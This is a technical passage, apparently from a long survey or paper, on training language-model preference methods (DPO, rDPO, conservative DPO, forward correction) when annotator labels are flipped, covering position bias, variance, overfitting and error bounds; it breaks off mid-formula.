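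The identity ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z gives the size of the lemma's error. When the flip rate varies, flips add the average of ε(w, l)·z to the clean logistic loss, where z is the margin under the clean label. Under the lemma they would add ε̄ times the average margin, so the error is the covariance between flip rate and margin across pairs. Suppose models A and B each win half of the comparisons, and one reward model has a margin of 4 wherever A won and 1 wherever B won, while another has these margins reversed. Both reward models have the same clean loss, and under the lemma flips should add 0.25 to each. On the fixed-order data they add 0.1 to the first and 0.4 to the second, so training favors the first, which is surer of A's wins.

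How much harm this does depends on whether the clean labels are certain. If A's answer is always the clean winner, the dataset records it as the winner 100% of the time, and if it never is, 20% of the time. The majority label is right in both cases. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) likewise obtains tolerance to flip rates that vary between inputs only if the Bayes risk is zero, meaning the best possible classifier makes no mistakes on clean labels. Preference data do not meet that condition when annotators sincerely disagree.

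Nishimori and colleagues' own GPT-4 example has a fixed order too. In its extreme version, which their limit on the flip rates excludes, GPT-4 wins every comparison in the dataset. If GPT-3.5 wrote the better response for 30% of prompts, the lemma's formula would give a moderate-looking rate of 0.3, but no training method could identify which 30% of the labels were wrong. Shuffling the responses would not help either, because random order only removes biases toward a slot, and this annotator favors GPT-4 in either slot.

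The paper states most of its assumptions. The score must be antisymmetric, the flip probability may depend only on the clean label, and both flip rates must be below 1/2. It also lists instance-independent noise as a limitation, because annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. However, the appendix gives no condition on how the order is chosen, and the conclusion does not follow without one. The condition holds automatically in the common setting where both responses are independent samples from the same policy. Each pair is then equally likely to appear in either order, and the lemma is correct as stated.

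The 2025 experiments flip labels at a single rate, so they do not test the reduction. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues keep the claim in the journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026). They write in the abstract that asymmetric preference noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise", but do not mention the order of the responses.

### What the slots can reveal

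Preference datasets commonly store a "chosen" and a "rejected" response and drop the original order. If the order was random, the stored data depend on the flip rates for the two slots only through their average. Annotators with rates (0, 0.2), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0) for slots one and two produce the same distribution of winners and losers, so the two rates can't be recovered from those records. This doesn't affect training, because the loss depends only on the average. A later section covers how to estimate that average. But dropping the order also removes the most direct way to check whether it was random.

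With the slots on file and a random order, the share of comparisons in which the annotator picks slot one is

f = 1/2 + (ε₂ − ε₁)/2.

This gives the difference between the rates but not their average, because equal rates leave f at 1/2 however large they are. The average ε̄ is, however, at least the distance between f and 1/2.

*PerSo* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in persuasion, includes a task in which 15 language models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve of the models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two versions of DeepSeek-V3, picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time, so position bias alone gave the most biased of them an average flip rate of at least 15.5%. The same calculation does not work for the benchmark's human annotators, because the second option was correct in most of the comparisons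 they saw, and a preference for it could reflect either bias or competence.

In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators preferred response A in 58% to 64% of non-tied judgments on every criterion except safety. If the order was random, the average flip rate would be at least 8% to 14%, depending on the criterion. But if the stronger models' responses appeared more often as A, the preference could reflect quality instead.

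Showing each pair in both orders is more informative. Mikhailov and colleagues did this with twelve language models as judges, from small open models to GPT-5. The judges kept their verdict after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They picked slot one in both orders in 15.0% and slot two in both orders in 4.2%. If every comparison in these last two groups had a definite better response, position alone would reverse 15.0% of labels when the better response came second and 4.2% when it came first. Randomizing the order would average these to a single flip rate of 9.6%, before counting other errors.

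The reduction also assumes that ε₁ and ε₂ are the same for all content, which randomizing the order cannot guarantee. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025) in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film, with every pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs with recorded positions, the models picked the first description 11% to 92% of the time, and position decided 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. An item decided by position gives one vote to each description, so the flip rate is half the share of such items, or 20% at the median. Żatuchin describes the net effect as compression toward 0.5, which is what symmetric flips do to a win probability.

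The rate was not constant for each judge, though. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the items by position when it had written the product description itself, and 26% when another model had. The corresponding flip rates are 36% and 13%. Across the four sets of runs that allow this comparison, the averages for a judge's own text and other models' text were almost equal, at 42% and 41%, because Mixtral 8x22B showed the opposite pattern. These averages don't help someone who collects all their labels from one judge. With Llama's labels, the noise would depend on which model wrote the text, even if the order were random.

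## Correcting the loss when the flip rate is known

Flipped labels distort the average loss by an amount that depends on the flip rate. Someone who knows the rate, perhaps from rechecking a sample of labels, can change the loss so that the distortion cancels on average. Natarajan and colleagues' 2013 method does this for any loss and any scoring model, as long as the flip probability depends only on the clean label.

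### Two equations for two unknowns

Take a pair in which the model scores the first response s above the second. On clean labels, the loss is ℓ(s) if the first response wins and ℓ(−s) if the second wins. The corrected loss replaces these with two new values, A when the dataset has the first response as the winner and B when it has the second. Let ε₁ and ε₂ again be the flip rates when the clean winner is in slot one and slot two. The average over flips should equal the clean loss in both cases:

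(1 − ε₁)A + ε₁B = ℓ(s)

ε₂A + (1 − ε₂)B = ℓ(−s)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε₂ and the second by ε₁, then subtracting, removes B and leaves (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)A on the left. The same steps with the roles exchanged give B, so

A = [(1 − ε₂)ℓ(s) − ε₁ℓ(−s)] / (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)

B = [(1 − ε₁)ℓ(−s) − ε₂ℓ(s)] / (1 − ε₁ − ε₂).

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) prints the two as a single formula and credits it to Natarajan and colleagues.

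The previous section's annotator never errs when the better response comes first and errs 20% of the time when it comes second. For this annotator, A = ℓ(s) and B = 1.25ℓ(−s) − 0.25ℓ(s). The correction changes only the loss on recorded wins for the second response, even though only recorded wins for the first can be wrong. A clean win for the first response is always recorded correctly, so A has to equal ℓ(s). A clean win for the second is recorded as a win for the first 20% of the time and then contributes ℓ(s), so B, which applies the other 80% of the time, has to bring the average loss to ℓ(−s).

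With a single rate ε, both values become the same function of the margin z:

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues apply this loss to DPO's margin and call the method robust DPO, or rDPO. They also use the loss to train the reward model in RLHF. When ε = 0, the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary loss.

To prove it unbiased, let z be the margin under the clean label. The observed margin is z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so the average of (1 − 2ε)ℓ̃ is

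(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)].

The two terms in ℓ(−z) cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]ℓ(z). This equals (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z), so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives ℓ(z).

For example, let the flip rate be ε = 0.2 and let z = 2. The ordinary losses are ℓ(2) = 0.127 and ℓ(−2) = 2.127. With the right label, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 = −0.54. With the flipped label, it is (0.8 × 2.127 − 0.2 × 0.127)/0.6 = 2.79. The average over label flips is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 = 0.127, which equals ℓ(2).

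Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z for the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − (ε/(1 − 2ε))z.

On average, flips add ε times the clean margin to the loss. The dataset contains only observed margins, which average 1 − 2ε times the clean margin, so the correction subtracts ε/(1 − 2ε) times the observed margin. For log-linear policies, this is the same as dividing m, the average winner-minus-loser feature vector, by 1 − 2ε, which undoes its shrinkage. The correction adds only a linear term, so the loss remains convex in the parameters of such a policy.

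With unlimited data, the corrected loss therefore ranks all models in the same order as the clean loss. It corrects the ranking in the example where the fitted model placed c above d, because its minimizer recovers the gaps of 2, 2 and 4.5. It also orders all four pairs correctly in the counterexample built on Long and Servedio's theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to ℓ̃ because it covers losses that tend to zero for large margins, and ℓ̃ decreases without bound.

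### Conservative DPO and the likelihood of flipped data

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed a different loss for noisy preferences in 2023. His conservative DPO averages the losses on the recorded label and its reverse:

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz.

The term that conservative DPO adds has the opposite sign to the one in rDPO. Flips have already added εz on average, and conservative DPO adds a similar penalty again. In the earlier example, a response wins 80% of clean comparisons and, at ε = 0.2, 68% of recorded ones. Conservative DPO fits a win probability of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608, as if the labels had gone through a second round of flips. The fitted reward gap is 0.44, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary loss and 1.39 for rDPO, which matches the clean value.

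Conservative DPO makes more sense for a pair about which the rest of the data carry no information. If either response is equally likely to be better before labeling, the recorded winner is the clean winner with probability 1 − ε, and conservative DPO averages the ordinary loss over the two possibilities. A model that generalizes from thousands of other comparisons has more evidence than the pair's own label, so the penalty discounts the labels too heavily.

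The third option is to fit the observed labels with a model that includes the flips. If the model gives the recorded winner a clean win probability of σ(z), the probability of seeing that label is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z), and the loss is

−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z)).

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) traces this likelihood to Copas's 1988 work on logistic regression with misclassified outcomes. For classification with more than two classes, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) calls it forward correction, because it passes the model's predictions forward through the flip probabilities before comparing them with the labels. The same paper calls Natarajan's method backward correction, because it multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix of flip probabilities.

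Forward correction has a weaker guarantee. Its average over flips differs from the clean loss. At z = 2 and ε = 0.2, the average is 0.51 and the clean loss is 0.127. But its minimizer on noisy labels is the same as the original loss's minimizer on clean labels if the loss is probability-estimating and the model is flexible enough to match the probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO as an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss by Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

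### The three gradients

For each loss, the gradient is a weight times the push that widens the observed margin. The ordinary weight is σ(−z). Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it and that conservative DPO subtracts ε. For forward correction, the weight is c − σ(z), where

c = (1 − ε)σ(z) / (ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z))

is the probability, according to the model, that the label is correct. At ε = 0.2 the weights are:

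| Observed margin z | Ordinary DPO | rDPO | Conservative DPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The weights differ most when the model strongly disagrees with the label, at z = −4. rDPO gives its largest weight there, while forward correction gives almost none, because under the model the label has only a 7% chance of being right. The small weight protects the model from flipped labels once it is mostly right, but a model that is confidently wrong will also learn little from the correct labels that contradict it. The forward-corrected loss is not convex, so the result of training can depend on the starting point.

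rDPO's larger weight applies to flipped labels too, so each flipped label does more damage than under ordinary DPO. At the start of training, every label has a weight of 0.83. Four labels in five push the right way, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5, the value for clean labels. It is 0.3 for ordinary DPO and 0.18 for conservative DPO.

The corrected loss is preferable when the model class is restricted, as with log-linear policies. If no parameter setting matches every win probability, forward correction finds the best fit to the flipped probabilities, which may not be the best fit to the clean ones. The corrected loss also lets developers estimate a finished model's clean loss from held-out noisy labels. Forward correction suits flexible models trained on limited data. Conservative DPO mainly restrains overconfidence and does not remove the effect of flips.

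Simulations by Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. They drew 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model with 10 or 50 Gaussian features, flipped some labels at random and measured the error in the fitted parameters relative to their true size. Clean labels gave an error of 0.16. With 20% flips, the error was 0.56 for the ordinary loss, 0.61 for conservative DPO, 0.30 for rDPO and 0.29 for forward correction. With 40% flips, the errors were 0.87, 0.88, 0.67 and 0.63, in the same order. Luo and colleagues chose each method's ε using held-out clean labels, which real preference datasets rarely have.

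Almost all of the gain was in the size of the reward gaps. The average angle between the fitted and true parameters was 0.383 radians for both ordinary DPO and rDPO, and 0.374 for forward correction. For features with a symmetric distribution such as the Gaussian, random flips shrink the fitted parameters without changing their direction, so the ordinary loss already ranks responses about as well as rDPO.

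### Squared loss, hinge loss and rankings

For any loss, the corrected version can be written as

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) + (ε/(1 − 2ε))[ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z)].

Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same correction therefore covers IPO and SLiC, neither of which assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

For IPO, ℓ(z) = (z − 1/2)² and ℓ(z) − ℓ(−z) = −2z, so the corrected loss is (z − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)))² up to a constant. The correction only moves the target margin, from 0.5 to 0.83 at ε = 0.2. Since z is β times a difference of log-ratios, ordinary IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε has the same minimizer. Developers who already tune β for IPO therefore gain nothing from a separate correction under symmetric noise.

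Correcting SLiC's hinge loss makes it non-convex. A convex function's slope never decreases, but at ε = 0.2 the corrected loss has slope −1.33 below a margin of −1, −1.67 between −1 and 1, and −0.33 above 1. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss still equals the ordinary hinge loss, but on a finite dataset, training even a linear scorer can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For rankings of K responses, let N = K! be the number of possible orders. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the annotator's ranking is replaced with probability ε by one of the other N − 1, each equally likely. Their corrected loss can be rearranged as

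If the recorded ranking is wrong with probability ε, and each of the N − 1 wrong rankings is equally likely to be recorded, the corrected loss is [(N − 1) × (loss of the recorded ranking) − ε × (sum of the losses of all N rankings)] / (N(1 − ε) − 1).

With N = 2, this is the formula for pairs. The sum has 24 terms for four responses and 40,320 for eight. The noise model is also unrealistic for longer rankings, because it makes swapping two neighbors as likely as reversing the whole order.

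### The variance of the corrected loss

The corrected loss has the right average, but it varies more from label to label. For a pair with clean margin z, it takes one of two values, and the gap between them is z/(1 − 2ε). A quantity that takes the higher of two values with probability ε has variance ε(1 − ε) times the squared gap, so the variance is

ε(1 − ε)z² / (1 − 2ε)².

The ordinary loss on flipped labels has a standard deviation of z√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the flip rate, and the correction multiplies this by 1/(1 − 2ε). At z = 2, the corrected loss has a standard deviation of 1.33 when ε = 0.2, about ten times the clean loss of 0.127, and 4.9 when ε = 0.4.

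Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the corrected loss by 1 − 2ε and bound the variance of the result by a constant. This scaling reduces the variance and keeps the same minimizer, but it also multiplies the differences in loss between models by 1 − 2ε, so choosing between models is no easier.

Because the unbiased correction increases variance, it may not be the most accurate one on a finite dataset. A smaller correction leaves some bias but adds less variance. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) replaces the two flip rates in Natarajan's loss with free parameters and optimizes them. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known ε in their theory but suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

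### A loss with no lower limit

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss is always positive. With the logistic loss, the corrected loss ℓ̃(z) has no lower limit. At ε = 0.2, it is −0.54 at a margin of 2, −3.3 at 10 and −33 at 100. The gradient weight on each label never falls below 1/3, while under ordinary DPO it is about 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

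Preference datasets usually have one label per pair. If a model is flexible enough to give every recorded winner a higher score, training can reduce the total loss without limit by widening every margin, including those on flipped labels. Unbiasedness does not prevent this because it holds for a model fixed before the labels are drawn, and a trained model depends on its labels.

A model does not have to memorize everything for this to happen. Let C be the sum of the margins on pairs that the model orders as recorded, and W the sum of the sizes of the margins on pairs that it orders the other way. If the model multiplies all its margins by a large number t, the ordinary loss grows like tW, and the correction subtracts t(C − W)ε/(1 − 2ε). The total falls without limit if

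W/C < ε/(1 − ε).

The threshold is 0.25 at ε = 0.2 and 0.67 at ε = 0.4. Suppose every clean label is certain and a model orders every pair correctly, with equal margins. If exactly 20% of the labels are flipped, W/C is 0.25, equal to the threshold for ε = 0.2. If only 19% happen to be flipped, the ratio is 0.235, and even this model can lower the corrected loss without limit by widening its margins. Memorizing some of the flipped labels lowers the ratio further.

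Wide margins are a particular problem in DPO because they can drive the recorded loser's probability towards zero. The winner's probability cannot exceed one, so its implicit reward has a ceiling, and beyond some point the margin can grow only if the loser's probability shrinks. The coefficient β does not prevent this, because it only rescales the margin in the DPO loss, which has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

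### What happens in trained networks

These results are derivations. The clearest evidence that the problem is real comes from image classification. In *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two sets of unlabeled images, knowing only the share of positive examples in each. Suppose the shares are 80% and 20%, the sets are the same size and the classes are balanced. Treating the first set as positive and the second as negative is then the same as having labels with 20% symmetric flips. With these values, their unbiased estimator is exactly the corrected loss at ε = 0.2.

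Their task of separating even from odd handwritten digits meets these conditions. The table gives the test accuracy of a five-layer network after 200 epochs of training with the logistic loss. The clipped version replaces a negative estimate of a class's average loss with zero.

| Equivalent flip rate | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Corrected loss, fall from best epoch | Clipped corrected loss |
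|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 18.1 points | 95.2% |
| 30% | 70.6% | 64.7% | 29.8 points | 93.0% |
| 40% | 59.9% | 53.3% | 37.7 points | 88.1% |

The corrected loss gave lower final accuracy than the ordinary loss at every flip rate. But with a linear classifier it gave higher accuracy, at 89.8% against 89.3% for 20% flips and 87.2% against 84.6% for 40%. This fits the condition on W/C, since a linear model has too few parameters to memorize the flipped labels. Across datasets, models and optimizers, Lu and colleagues found that severe overfitting tended to occur when the average training loss went negative. They conjecture that the two are causally linked. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) connects negative average losses with overfitting in several other kinds of learning from incomplete labels.

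The published rDPO runs are much shorter. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, the policy trained on 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data. The average reward was 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 200 to step 1,000, so the policy did not collapse. The pairs came from groups of four reviews of the same film, so one review could appear in up to three pairs, which makes a flipped label harder to fit without contradicting other labels. This result is reassuring for short runs, but it is little evidence about training a large model for many epochs on pairs that share no responses.

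### Remedies

Chowdhury and colleagues' theorems assume bounded parameters and bounded policy scores, which limits the margins and therefore the loss. If the bound is loose, training tends to push the margins up to it, so the bound must also be tuned. Luo and colleagues added a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Such a penalty eventually outweighs any linear gain, but perhaps too late. Lu and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout at ordinary strengths did not stop the overfitting.

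Early stopping would have helped a lot in the digit experiment, where the corrected loss reached about 96% accuracy at its best epoch with 20% flips. Noisy held-out labels are enough to find a good stopping point. Under symmetric noise, a model with clean accuracy a has an expected accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)a on observed labels, so ranking models by either accuracy gives the same order. Held-out accuracy is also more stable than the held-out corrected loss, which a few examples with wide margins can dominate.

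Clipping is justified because the clean average loss cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must be an error. Lu and colleagues also tried the absolute value and a steeper multiple of it, which penalize a negative estimate instead of setting it to zero. *A Unified Empirical Risk Minimization Framework for Flexible N-Tuples Weak Supervision* (2025) uses the same family of functions. All of these corrections, including clipping, make the estimate slightly too high on average. Lu and colleagues prove that this bias disappears exponentially fast as the dataset grows, and *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) reports that a corrected estimator converges at the same rate as one without clipping.

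For rDPO, clipping would apply to the average corrected loss over a batch. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a model has the right margin of 2 on every pair. The average over 16 pairs is negative whenever the batch contains at most two flipped labels, which happens 35% of the time. With 256 pairs, the average is negative about 6% of the time. Clipping would therefore often interrupt training on small batches when nothing was wrong.

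Forward correction avoids the problem because its loss stays between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, or 0.22 and 1.61 at ε = 0.2. It doesn't prevent memorization, since a wider margin still lowers the loss on a flipped label, but the gain soon becomes negligible. Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections with known flip rates. On film reviews, a two-class problem, the corrections performed nearly equally. With 10% symmetric flips, a word-embedding model reached 85.3% accuracy with either correction and 84.6% with none. On a ten-class problem with 20% flips, a 32-layer image network reached 87.7% with forward correction, 86.6% with none and 83.0% with backward correction, in a single run. They suggest that the gap comes from inverting the matrix of flip probabilities or from the change in the loss surface, rather than from a statistical difference between the corrections. With two classes,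 the inversion only divides by 1 − 2ε, so the shape of the loss is the more likely cause of a gap on preference data.

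## Error bounds for DPO trained on the corrected loss

The corrected loss equals the clean loss on average, but this does not show how good a policy trained on a particular dataset will be. Chowdhury and colleagues address this for log-linear policies with two theorems. The first bounds the distance between the trained parameters and those of the optimal policy, and the second converts that distance into lost reward.

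### The two theorems

Let θ* be the parameters of π*, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average corrected loss over n comparisons, and π̂ the resulting policy. With d features, the first theorem says that, with high probability,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ C · 1/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Here C is a constant that depends on the confidence level, β is DPO's coefficient, ε is the flip rate, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. This γ is unrelated to the cluster tightness in Im and Li's theorem. The distance on the left is the root-mean-square of (θ̂ − θ*)·v over the sampled pairs, where v is the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. A log-linear policy's log-odds between two responses are θ·v, so the distance is the typical error in those log-odds.

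The second theorem assumes that no reward exceeds r_max. If r(π) is the average reward of policy π, then

r(π*) − r(π̂) ≤ r_max · √(κ/2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖.

The coverage number κ compares how much the features vary under other policies with how much they vary under the reference policy. A small gap means that π̂ earns nearly as much reward as π*, the policy DPO is meant to learn. That may still be less than the highest possible reward, because π* also has to stay near the reference policy.

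### From labels to parameters to reward

The proof starts from the gradient. Take a pair where the model scores the first response s above the second, and let y be 1 if the dataset has the first response as the winner and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the corrected loss with respect to s is

σ(s) − ỹ, where ỹ = (y − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) describe the correction as shifting and scaling the labels in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. At ε = 0.2, a recorded win counts as 1.33 wins and a recorded loss as −0.33. The recorded label y has average q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so the corrected label ỹ has average p. At θ* the model's σ(s) also equals p, so the average gradient is zero.

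On a finite dataset, random error keeps the gradient at θ* from being exactly zero. The two values of ỹ are 1/(1 − 2ε) apart, so this error grows by that factor. With n comparisons and d feature directions, it is of order β/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n).

How far this error moves the minimum depends on the curvature of the loss. The correction only adds a linear term, so the second derivative of the loss with respect to s is still σ′(s) = σ(s)σ(−s). The constant γ is the smallest value of σ′ over all allowed parameters and pairs, so the curvature is at least γβ². Dividing the gradient error by this curvature gives the first theorem.

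The last step converts the bound on parameter error into a bound on reward. Two policies' average rewards differ by at most r_max times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. For log-linear policies, the KL divergence is half the variance of (θ̂ − θ*)·ψ(a), where a is drawn from a policy whose parameters lie between θ* and θ̂. The first theorem bounds this variance only for responses drawn from the reference policy, so the reward bound also depends on κ, the largest factor by which switching from the reference policy to another policy in the class can increase the variance in any direction of feature space.

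### What flips cost in data

In the theorems, the n needed to guarantee a reward gap below a fixed level is proportional to κd/(γ²β²(1 − 2ε)²), so flips multiply the required data by 1/(1 − 2ε)². A dataset with 20% flips needs about 27,800 comparisons to match the guarantee for 10,000 clean ones.

This factor compares two upper bounds, and the actual cost is higher when the clean preferences are one-sided. A clean label has variance p(1 − p), while ỹ has variance p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². The ratio of the two is the number of flipped labels needed to match one clean label on the same kind of pair:

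| Flip rate ε | Factor in the theorem (exact at p = 0.5) | Cost at p = 0.8 | Cost at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 28.6 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 38.5 | 127 |

No other loss avoids this increase in variance. Fisher information measures how informative one label is about the score gap s, and it sets a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate of s. It is p(1 − p) for a clean label and (1 − 2ε)²p²(1 − p)²/(q(1 − q)) for a label flipped with probability ε. The table gives the ratio of the two. Since q is closer to 1/2 than p is, a noisy label carries at most (1 − 2ε)² times the information of a clean one.

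According to Zhou and colleagues, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the error matches a lower bound that Chowdhury and others proved in 2023 for private labels. Weng, He and Zhou (2025) also call the factor optimal in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. Labels are made private by deliberately flipping some of them, so that nobody can be sure what a respondent said. The flip rate is then known exactly and does not depend on the content, as the theorems require. A common privacy setting flips 27% of labels, which multiplies the data requirement by 4.7.

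The simulations by Luo and colleagues are roughly consistent with the factor. The squared error of rDPO's fitted parameters was 3.5 times the clean value with 20% flips and 17.5 times with 40%. The comparison is loose because these figures are averages over several settings, and a small penalty on the parameters limits the size of the errors.

The factor also affects how to spend a labeling budget. With 20% flips, taking the majority of three labels per pair lowers the flip rate to 10.4%, if the flips are independent. Matching one clean label takes 1.6 such pairs, or 4.8 labels, compared with 2.8 labels when each pair gets only one. So if new responses are cheap, labeling new pairs is the better use of the money.

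### Curvature and wide margins

If M is the widest margin that the allowed parameters can produce, then

γ = 1/(2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)).

The constant γ is 0.25 when the limit on margins, M, is 0. It falls to 0.105 at M = 2, 0.018 at M = 4 and 0.000045 at M = 10. Because the required data grow as 1/γ², raising M from 2 to 4 multiplies the requirement by 35, a larger increase than 40% flips cause in the theorem. For parameters of length at most B and features of length at most L, M is 4βLB. With L = 1 and β = 0.1, B = 10 gives M = 4 and B = 25 gives M = 10.

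Without a bound on the parameters, γ would be zero and the theorem would be vacuous. Yang and colleagues need a bounded training region for the same reason in their guarantees for DPO under attack.

The dependence on γ is pessimistic because γ describes the flattest point of the loss that any pair can reach, while most datasets also contain close pairs, where the loss curves more. With clean labels, a wide-margin pair has a nearly certain label, so low noise partly offsets low curvature. Flips remove this offset because the noise they add does not shrink as the margin grows. If every pair had a clean margin of 4, 20% flips would multiply the required data by 26.

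Chowdhury and colleagues also say that γ shrinks exponentially as β grows, but this assumes a fixed limit on the parameters. If the reward is fixed instead, the optimal policy's margins equal the reward gaps for every β, so γ need not change. The separate factor 1/β remains because DPO turns reward gaps into odds through exp(gap/β), so a smaller β magnifies any error in the reward.

The bounds are more useful for comparing settings than for choosing a dataset size. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1, a target gap of 0.1, β = 0.1, M = 1, and d and κ both equal to 4,096, the bound requires over a trillion comparisons, even if the labels are clean and every unstated constant is 1.

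### Coverage by the reference policy

To illustrate coverage, suppose the only feature is whether a response contains a table. If the reference policy writes a table 1% of the time, the feature's variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A policy that writes tables half the time has a variance of 0.25, so κ is about 25, and the theorem requires 25 times as much data as it would if the reference policy also wrote tables half the time. If the reference policy never writes a table, κ is infinite. The second theorem excludes this case by assuming that every direction in feature space has some variance under the reference policy. Chowdhury and colleagues think it reasonable to expect κ to grow in proportion to d, which would make the required data proportional to d².

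Their reward bound also has a second term, of order √κ · (d/n)^(1/4), unless the sampled pairs vary in every feature direction. Halving this term takes 16 times as much data. The term arises because the proof adds a regularizer λ of order √(d/n) to make up for features that are rare in the sample, and the regularizer adds an error proportional to √λ. Zhou and colleagues show that a λ of order d/n, up to a logarithm, is enough. This removes the slower term and gives a reward gap of order √(d/n) for the same estimator.

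κ depends on every policy in the class, including bad ones. Zhou and colleagues say standard DPO cannot avoid this dependence, whereas RLHF can if it optimizes a cautious reward estimate that allows for uncertainty. RLHF then needs the data to cover only the policy it is compared with.

Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable even with clean labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a worst-case lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs sampled from the reference policy, and the bound depends on coverage and dimension. If the best response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under that policy, it appears on average once in 5,000 pairs.

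### When the noise model is wrong

The theorems assume that developers know ε. If the true rate is ε and they use ε′, the corrected loss pulls the fitted win probability towards

1/2 + ((1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε′)) · (p − 1/2).

Suppose a response wins 90% of clean comparisons and the true flip rate is 0.2. If the corrected loss assumes a flip rate of 0.1, the fitted probability is 80%. If it assumes 0.3, the fit would require a probability of 110%, which no score can produce, so the margin on that pair grows until it reaches the limit on the parameters. More data does not reduce either error.

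The theorems also assume that flips do not depend on the pair. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who can set a share α of the labels after seeing the data. The reward bound for the same estimator then gains a term proportional to √α/γ, which does not shrink as n grows. If the adversary acts after the random flips, this term is larger by another factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), because the correction magnifies the false labels too. Weng and colleagues obtain a term proportional to α instead of √α, but for a different method with a squared loss. They also assume a weaker adversary who cannot choose which labels to corrupt.

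The third assumption is that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the class of policies contains π*. If the features cannot express π*, training on the corrected loss still approaches the policy with the lowest clean loss, but that policy may have a much lower reward than π*. Chowdhury and colleagues say that similar bounds hold for the probit model, which replaces the logistic function with the Gaussian one.

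### Neural policies

The first theorem also covers neural networks, but the error bound then has a term that does not depend on n:

C′ · B · √(α₂/(γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B).

Here C′ is a constant, α₁ bounds the gradient of the network's score with respect to its parameters, and α₂ bounds the second derivative. A linear score has α₂ = 0, so the term is zero for log-linear policies. A neural network's score is nonlinear in its parameters, and its curvature can cancel the upward curvature of the logistic loss. With β = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and M = 4, an α₂ above about 0.001 makes the square root larger than one. The bound then adds little to the assumption that the parameter norm is at most B.

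This is partly a limit of the proof technique. Distance between parameters is a poor measure of error for neural networks because different parameters can produce the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the parameters but not the output.

Weng and colleagues measure the error in the predicted win probabilities instead. They train on the forward-corrected likelihood and add a penalty, based on the ratio π/π_ref, that keeps the policy closer to the reference. Their reward gap is proportional to

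exp(2R_max) · √C_π · 1/(1 − 2ε) · √(log|Π|/n),

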